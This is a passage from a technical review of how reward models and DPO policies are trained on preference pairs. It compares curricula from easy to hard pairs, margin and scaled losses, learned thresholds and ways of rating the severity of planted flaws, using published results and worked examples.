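Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, also sort pairs from easy to hard but change the loss for the hardest pairs. They measure difficulty by the gap between the quality ratings that a language model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs have a gap below 0.5. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the other pairs first, then switches to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for these hard pairs. SFT trains the policy to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. This avoids the falling probabilities that DPO can cause when the two responses are similar.

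The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled score removes the estimated advantage of longer answers. SelectiveDPO also sorts pairs from easy to hard, but drops the hardest ones.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
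| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

SelectiveDPO's raw win rate is nearly 14 points above ordinary DPO's, but its length-controlled rate is slightly lower. This is consistent with the spurious-feature objection, which predicts that training on easy pairs teaches the policy to write longer answers. It isn't a clean test, since SelectiveDPO also discards data, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model and dataset in the paper. MixDPO improved both AlpacaEval scores but did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. Other researchers had trained and released the ordinary DPO model, so the differences may partly reflect training settings.

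The ablations are more useful for separating the effects of the method's parts. DPO on sorted pairs beat DPO on randomly ordered pairs, which suggests that order matters. When the researchers varied only the treatment of the hard pairs, imitating the chosen responses gave a better length-controlled win rate than dropping the pairs, which suggests that the hard pairs still have some value.

The choice of which pairs to treat as hard turned out to be delicate:

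| Change to MixDPO | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None (rating gap below 0.5 is hard) | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Rating gap below 1 is hard | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Rating gap below 1.5 is hard | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Hardest tenth swapped with the next hardest | 8.7 | 30.3 |
| Difficulty from a reward model's score gap | 7.1 | 28.0 |
| Difficulty from the distance between text embeddings | 8.8 | 19.1 |

At the highest threshold, about half the pairs went to SFT, and the policy was about as bad as before preference training. Most of the fairly close pairs were evidently more useful for preference training than for SFT. The swap erased the whole length-controlled advantage over ordinary DPO, so the gain depends heavily on picking the right tenth of the data. Pang and colleagues nonetheless present the swap as a test of robustness, because the result stays near that of other methods.

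The switch to SFT would help little when training a reward model on planted flaws, because a model that outputs only a score can't imitate a response, and ignoring the rejected response would discard the planted flaw. MixDPO's measure of difficulty also suits these pairs poorly. Careful raters would score "at least 64 °C" far below "at least 74 °C", so MixDPO would treat the pair as easy even though the wording is almost identical. In UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have larger distances between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts. Similarity in quality is separate from similarity in wording, and the experiments on curricula mostly concern quality.

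### Mixed levels or one level

The opposite approach is to keep only pairs with a large difference. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that the differences should be large and also similar to one another. They start from the fact that a dataset usually records a single vote for each pair. If the better response would win a share p of many votes, the ordinary loss treats p as though it were 1. They derive the mean squared error that this causes in the loss:

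error = [variance of p + (mean of p − 1)²] × mean of Δ²

The bracket shrinks when p is high and uniform. But the formula treats p and Δ as unrelated, although the paper estimates p as σ(Δ). With that estimate, one pair's error is [Δ × σ(−Δ)]². This is zero when the scores are equal, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and falls for wider gaps, so the closest pairs don't have the largest error. The conclusion can still be right for another reason. A single vote shifts the push on a pair by 1 − p from its long-run average, and this shift is largest, at 0.5, when the responses are evenly matched.

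The researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the score gap between the two responses in every training pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps. Random subsets of the same size served as controls. GPT-4 compared responses from the policies trained with these reward models to the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows the best result of each kind.

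| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Filtering improved all three policies. It also raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ(Δ), which measures how strongly the model favors the labeled ranking, but their accuracy on test pairs was about the same as with random subsets. Lin, Lu and colleagues found that keeping less than 50% to 60% of the data generally hurt the policies, and they attribute this to overly uniform preferences. So even this study gives some support to keeping a range of levels.

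The study can't show that uniform differences are better than varied ones, because its filter both raises the average gap and narrows the spread. For Mistral, the average gap rose from 1.33 to 2.13 while the variance fell from 1.07 to 0.76. Testing uniformity would require two sets with the same average gap and different spreads. The study also doesn't test the effect of training order, since it changes only which pairs the model sees.

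Wrong labels probably explain why the closest pairs did so badly. GPT-4 re-judged 512 pairs twelve times each and agreed with 83% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on small-gap pairs alone fell below 50% accuracy. Dropping pairs with such poor labels is sensible, but the same filter could remove the pairs a developer most wants to keep, because a planted near-miss can have a verified label even when the model's score gap is small.

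### A proposed schedule for planted flaws

A curriculum of planted flaws could combine these findings, but the following design is a proposal that none of the experiments above tests.

A curriculum that moves from blatant to subtle flaws should order them by how easy they are to detect. Ordering by severity alone would put "at least 64 °C" next to "serve it raw" because both are serious errors, but the wrong temperature is harder to spot and belongs near the end. A developer could prompt for flaws at several levels of subtlety, then check the order using the gap between a baseline reward model's scores for the good and flawed responses. Counting errors, as in SeaPO, would be a poor way to measure detectability.

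For the chicken question, the first stage could use "serve it raw", the second "at least 44 °C" and the third "at least 64 °C". The developer should verify the labels before assigning stages, because harmless edits such as "75 °C" would otherwise end up in the last stage.

The first stage needs the most care because the reward model can learn a spurious feature there. Its flaws should be blatant in content, while length, tone and formatting stay the same. For example, replacing a full answer about temperature with "Serve it raw" also makes the response shorter, so a better version would keep the original sentences and change only the advice. In some pairs, the rewritten copy should be the chosen response, so that the rewriting model's habits don't appear only in rejected responses.

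Each later stage could include some pairs from the one before. In the DPO experiments by Li and colleagues, adding a random sample of the previous stage's pairs, equal to 20% of the current stage's data, raised the Arena-Hard score from 39.8 to 41.2. For a reward model, these pairs might also prevent the last stage from weakening what the model learned about fluency or relevance.

To show that training from blatant to subtle flaws works, a developer would train reward models on the same pairs in three orders: blatant to subtle, subtle to blatant, and with all pairs shuffled individually. The three versions should use the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule, and each needs several runs. The developer should then test the models on natural errors and on comparisons in which the wrong answer is longer. If the blatant-to-subtle model does better than the others on ordinary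 test pairs but worse on these, it has learned a shortcut from the blatant pairs that the subtle pairs didn't remove.

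## Weighting pairs by severity

A developer can also train on pairs of all severity levels at once and use a rating to adjust each pair's term in the loss. In published experiments, this mostly raised benchmark accuracy by a point or two, and the best method varied between experiments. The ratings measured how strongly people or models preferred one response, not how much harm a flaw would do.

### Margins and scales

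Suppose each pair comes with a rating m, which is 1 if the chosen response is slightly better, 2 if it is better and 3 if it is much better. The rating can serve as a margin, subtracted from the score gap Δ inside the loss, or as a scale, which multiplies the whole loss:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the scaled form in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and worked through some example cases. The table shows four of them, all with m = 3. The last two columns add the size of each loss's gradient with respect to Δ, which is σ(m − Δ) for the margin loss and m σ(−Δ) for the scaled loss.

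| Δ | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

When the model ranks the pair correctly by 1 point, the margin loss is still 2.13. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its value. At Δ = 1 the two losses have nearly equal slopes, and training on either widens the gap between the two responses' scores.

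The two forms differ more at the extremes. When the model misranks the pair by 3 points, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00, and the scaled loss has a gradient almost three times as large. The margin loss's gradient can't exceed 1, however bad the mistake. When the model already ranks the pair correctly by 3 points, the scaled loss's gradient is close to zero, while the margin loss's gradient is still half its maximum.

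Wrong labels reveal another difference. For a group of pairs that the model can't tell apart, the plain loss settles at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the share of wrong labels. Multiplying every loss in the group by the same scale strengthens correct and wrong labels equally, so the settling point stays where it was. With a margin, the expected push becomes

(1 − ε) σ(m − Δ) − ε σ(m + Δ)

and setting this to zero gives wider gaps:

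| Wrong labels | Plain or scaled | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

A margin sets how far apart the scores of the two responses in a pair should be, even where the labels don't justify much confidence. Scaling a pair's loss changes how much that pair influences training when other pairs push the same model weights in different directions.

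### Margins for the strongest pairs

Meta used margins for Llama 2's reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it tried values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to separate. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

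Developers without human ratings can estimate preference strength from reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different order for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the opposite label.

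These averages measure how reliable the label is as well as how strong the preference is. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gaps, 54% on pairs with average gaps near zero, and 16% on the 500 pairs with the lowest.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two weakest tenths produced models worse than guessing, and the next two produced models at about 50% accuracy. The other six all worked, but the model trained on the strongest tenth wasn't the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose. In one of the strong pairs they print, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected response gives an address. They suggest that such pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn in place of more general features, as happened with blatant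 pairs in the three-feature example.

They tried two remedies. The adaptive margin uses a pair's average gap as m, so the strongest pairs get the highest targets. (The printed formula subtracts the margin after taking the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.) Soft labels treat every label as though it had a probability α of being wrong:

soft-label loss = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ)

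As with wrong labels, this loss is lowest at a finite gap, 2.2 for α = 0.1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap. On the strongest tenth, the margin alone helped a little, soft labels helped more, and the two together worked especially well. That makes sense if the model is relying on a shortcut, because it can use the same shortcut to meet the margin, while a soft label removes the incentive to rely on the shortcut ever more heavily.

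On the full dataset, adding a margin improved accuracy but gave little protection against wrong labels. Policies trained against the margin model drifted rapidly from their starting point late in training, as did those trained against the plain-loss model. Results were steadier when the researchers reversed or softened suspicious labels.

### The HelpSteer2 comparison

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the losses more directly, using human ratings. Three to five annotators rated most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. They dropped pairs whose three ratings spanned more than two points or whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

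The next table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns are for models that first learned to predict helpfulness ratings and then trained on the pairs.

| Loss | Average | Chat-Hard | Average, ratings first | Chat-Hard, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

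The scaled loss did best in both settings, with its largest lead over the plain loss on the difficult chat comparisons. However, the researchers tried three learning rates for each loss and up to four checkpoints per run, then reported the highest RewardBench score. This selection can easily create differences of a few tenths of a point. When they used the same ratings in DPO, the three losses produced policies with nearly identical Arena-Hard scores, between 52.6 and 52.9.

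Part of the advantage may come from label quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which get the smallest weight. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of slight, moderate and strong preferences, where 25%, 10% and 2% of the labels are wrong, the errors make up 12.3% of all labels but only 8.5% of the total weight when the weights are 1, 2 and 3. Cleaning the data had about as large an effect as scaling the loss. Putting back the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement lowered the best scaled model in the table from 93.7 to 92.7, the same score the plain loss achieved on the cleaned data.

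*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still used the scaled loss to train its standard reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a steeper version, used for the reward model INF-ORM, with weights of 1, 3 and 10. (The paper calls the weight a margin, but its formula multiplies the loss.) With equal numbers of pairs at each level, the strongest third would carry 71% of the total weight, compared with 50% under weights of 1, 2 and 3. In the paper's tests on role-playing conversations, this loss raised the overall score from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included general conversations.

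### Learning the numbers from data

A developer has to choose the size of a margin or scale, and people are poor at putting numbers on preferences. Chittepu and colleagues therefore compare one preference with another. An annotator sees two pairs and says in which of them the chosen response wins more clearly. The current gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ of the stronger pair − Δ of the weaker pair)

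If the weaker pair has a gap of 1.2, the stronger pair gets a margin of 1.2. Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing that pair's ranking. The method also limits the margin to a fixed range to keep training stable.

The researchers tested this on DPO policies and didn't train separate reward models. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, with comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's ratings. Win rates are against plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

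| Training | Accuracy, held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Scale from ratings | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Learned margins, all pairs equally often | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| Learned margins, random comparisons | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

In the fourth row, every pair served as the stronger one equally often. The resulting policy ranked far more held-out pairs correctly than any other, but it wrote worse answers than the policy in the last row, where strong preferences served as the stronger pair more often. Chittepu and colleagues found that the fourth-row policy had gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost it on strong ones, and they suspect that it overfitted noise in the weak ones.

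Weak preferences in this data evidently aren't the same as near-miss errors. On RewardBench, the fourth policy's accuracy was 69.8 on reasoning and 59.6 on difficult chat, compared with 75.9 and 64.5 for plain DPO. Small mistakes matter most in these categories, so emphasizing pairs that raters scored almost equally probably won't teach a model to notice near-misses.

Margins from ratings also gave clearly better policies than scales did here, unlike in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. However, the judge was trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the ratings, and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample.

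Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds instead. Their model divides the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and adjusts the boundaries during training. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 2. The probability of that rating is then

σ(2 − Δ) − σ(1 − Δ)

which is 0.24 at Δ = 1.5 but only 0.03 at Δ = 5. A gap can therefore be too wide as well as too narrow, whereas a margin only penalizes gaps that are too narrow.

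They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets. The table averages the six results for each method, using the version with the same thresholds in both directions.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 37.7 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Soft labels, varied by rating | 73.8 | 59.9 | 34.2 |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 39.3 |

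Learned thresholds have the best averages but came first in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six cases on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, so its lead in *HelpSteer2-Preference* isn't a general result. The main comparison leaves out the plain loss, so the table can't show how much the ratings helped.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of a ranking error fell by 87% compared with a plain model. That figure may overstate the improvement, because their method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the scores on a smaller scale, so the same mistake would produce a smaller measured error.

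### Why margins and hard negatives don't conflict

Margins based on preference strength seem to give the most weight to blatant pairs, while methods that search for hard negatives give the most weight to subtle ones. Both approaches can be right because a pair's weight in the gradient, σ(m − Δ), depends on how far the current reward gap Δ falls short of the target margin m. Margin methods raise m for pairs with a stronger preference, while hard-negative methods use the same m for every pair and select pairs with a small Δ.

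The next table shows the push on two edits of the chicken answer, at the start of training and after the model has learned to reject "serve it raw".

| Rejected response | Δ | m | Plain push | Margin push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serve it raw", start | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| "64 °C", start, rated slight | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "Serve it raw", later | 4 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
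| "64 °C", later, rated slight | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| "64 °C", later, rated grave | 0.2 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.35 |

At the start of training, the pair with the higher rating gets the stronger push. Later, "64 °C" gets the stronger push under every loss, even when it has the lower rating. INF-ORM's weight of 10 wouldn't change this, because it would raise the push on "serve it raw" to only 0.18. A margin slows the shift toward subtle pairs by pushing on blatant pairs for longer.

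*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes the plain loss as implicit hard-example mining for this reason. Strengthening the effect seems to add little. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several alternatives, including focal loss, which further reduces the weight of pairs the model already ranks confidently. Some did slightly better on difficult chat comparisons but lost accuracy on ordinary chat, and the plain loss had the highest average.

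A margin can depend on how difficult an example is instead of growing with how different two responses look. *APLOT* (2025) cites earlier work that did this when learning similarity between items.

### A grave flaw that looks minor

For planted flaws, the margin should follow severity, so "64 °C" should get about as large a margin as "serve it raw". The methods above would probably give it a small one or drop the pair. Suppose three annotators compare "at least 74 °C" with "at least 64 °C". One knows the official temperature and rates the correct answer much better (3). The other two think the answers are equally good but have to choose, and they give 1 and −1. The highest and lowest ratings are four points apart, so the HelpSteer2 procedure would discard the pair. Ten reward models that can't distinguish the correct temperature from the wrong one would produce an average gap near zero, and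 so almost no margin.

The developer who planted the error can set the severity rating without relying on anyone to notice the error. A wide score gap between the correct and degraded responses is useful because the scores also reflect style. In the RM-Bench estimates for chat, the best reward model of 2024 had a style gap of 1.8 and a content gap of 1.4. If training raised the content gap to 3 and left the style gap unchanged, the correct answer would usually score higher.

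A high margin may be difficult to reach on a subtle pair. If the model's representations of the two answers differ a tenth as much as those in a blatant pair, the final layer's weights in that direction must be ten times as large to produce the same difference in reward. Such large weights would also exaggerate harmless differences in the same direction, perhaps including the one between "74 °C" and "75 °C". And if the base model doesn't know the safe temperature, training toward a high margin keeps changing the model until another feature, such as a habit of the rewriting model, separates the two answers.

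A scale is the more cautious choice while the model can't yet detect the flaw, because it gives the pair more weight without setting a target for the reward gap. A margin is more attractive once the model ranks held-out examples of the same flaw correctly but with too small a gap. None of the experiments tests using a scale first and then a margin.

### How to rate a planted flaw

The easiest way to rate severity is to use the level requested in the editing prompt. A developer who asks for a grave flaw records m = 3, regardless of what the editing model writes. A harmless change to "75 °C" therefore gets the same rating as a grave change to "64 °C".

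A judge with a written rubric can rate the finished edit. Under the HelpSteer2 rubric, annotators choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, which puts "64 °C" at 3. Major differences in readability or formatting get the same rating, so the rubric could give a spurious feature as much weight as a dangerous error. A rubric for planted flaws should base the rating on what would happen to someone who relied on the answer. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 4 meant to separate errors like a wrong date from errors like an invented court ruling. But the kind of error alone is an unreliable guide to severity, because a wrong number can be harmless or fatal.

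The judge also needs to see the context. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) had a judge rate the severity of small errors in text recognized from images. The exact character changes explained only 39% to 58% of the variation in the ratings, and most of the severity depended on the line around the error. Similarly, replacing a 7 with a 6 is a serious error in a cooking temperature but a trivial one in an estimate of a chicken's feather count.

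Human ratings are more expensive and still noisy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, chance-corrected agreement on the original ratings was 0.49 and rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying ratings, disputed pairs and pairs that averaged to zero. They also found that annotators should compare the responses directly, because doing so produced a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had received equal helpfulness scores. With the comparison method of Chittepu and colleagues, raters could also judge which of two flaws would do more harm. In each case the developer should tell the raters what changed, or the ratings will measure how easily they noticed the change.

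### What a wrong rating does

A rating error does more damage at first with a scaled loss, but more later with a margin loss. Suppose a harmless edit such as "75 °C" is mistakenly rated 3. When the score gap Δ is 0, the scaled loss pushes the scores apart with strength 1.5 and the margin loss with strength 0.95. By the time the false gap reaches 3, the scaled loss pushes with strength 0.14 and the margin loss with 0.5.

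If a judge recognizes that an edit did no harm and rates its severity 0, a loss scaled by severity is zero and the pair has no effect on training. A margin of 0 gives the plain loss, which still pushes the two scores apart, with a gradient of magnitude 0.5 when they are equal. A developer who uses margins therefore has to remove harmless edits separately or train on them as ties.

Underrating severity is less serious. If "64 °C" is rated 1 instead of 3, both losses still favor the correct answer, but the margin loss sets a lower target and the scaled loss gives the pair a third of the weight it should have.

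A judge may also rate everything too high. Raising every rating by one point adds 1 to every margin and narrows the ratio between the largest and smallest scale from 3:1 to 2:1. Learned thresholds can adjust to such errors. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings by one level, even for every pair in the dataset, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original ratings.

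Severity also doesn't measure how likely the label is to be right. That calls for a third number, a confidence c between 0 and 1, alongside the margin m and a scale s:

loss = −c × s × log σ(Δ − m)

Because c and s are multiplied, a doubtful label on an important pair can get the same weight as a certain label on a less important one. The developer should still record them separately, since rechecking a label changes only c. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights pairs by confidence alone. In simulations with 20% or 30% of labels flipped, its method estimated preferences more accurately than the alternatives tested, and it lost little accuracy when every label was correct.

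For the "64 °C" edit, the official chart justifies both a high margin and a confidence near 1. A plot change that a judge thinks ruins a short story might get the same margin, but in the human check, about 40% of creative-writing edits didn't make the text worse, so without further checking, the plot change's confidence should be no higher than about 0.6.
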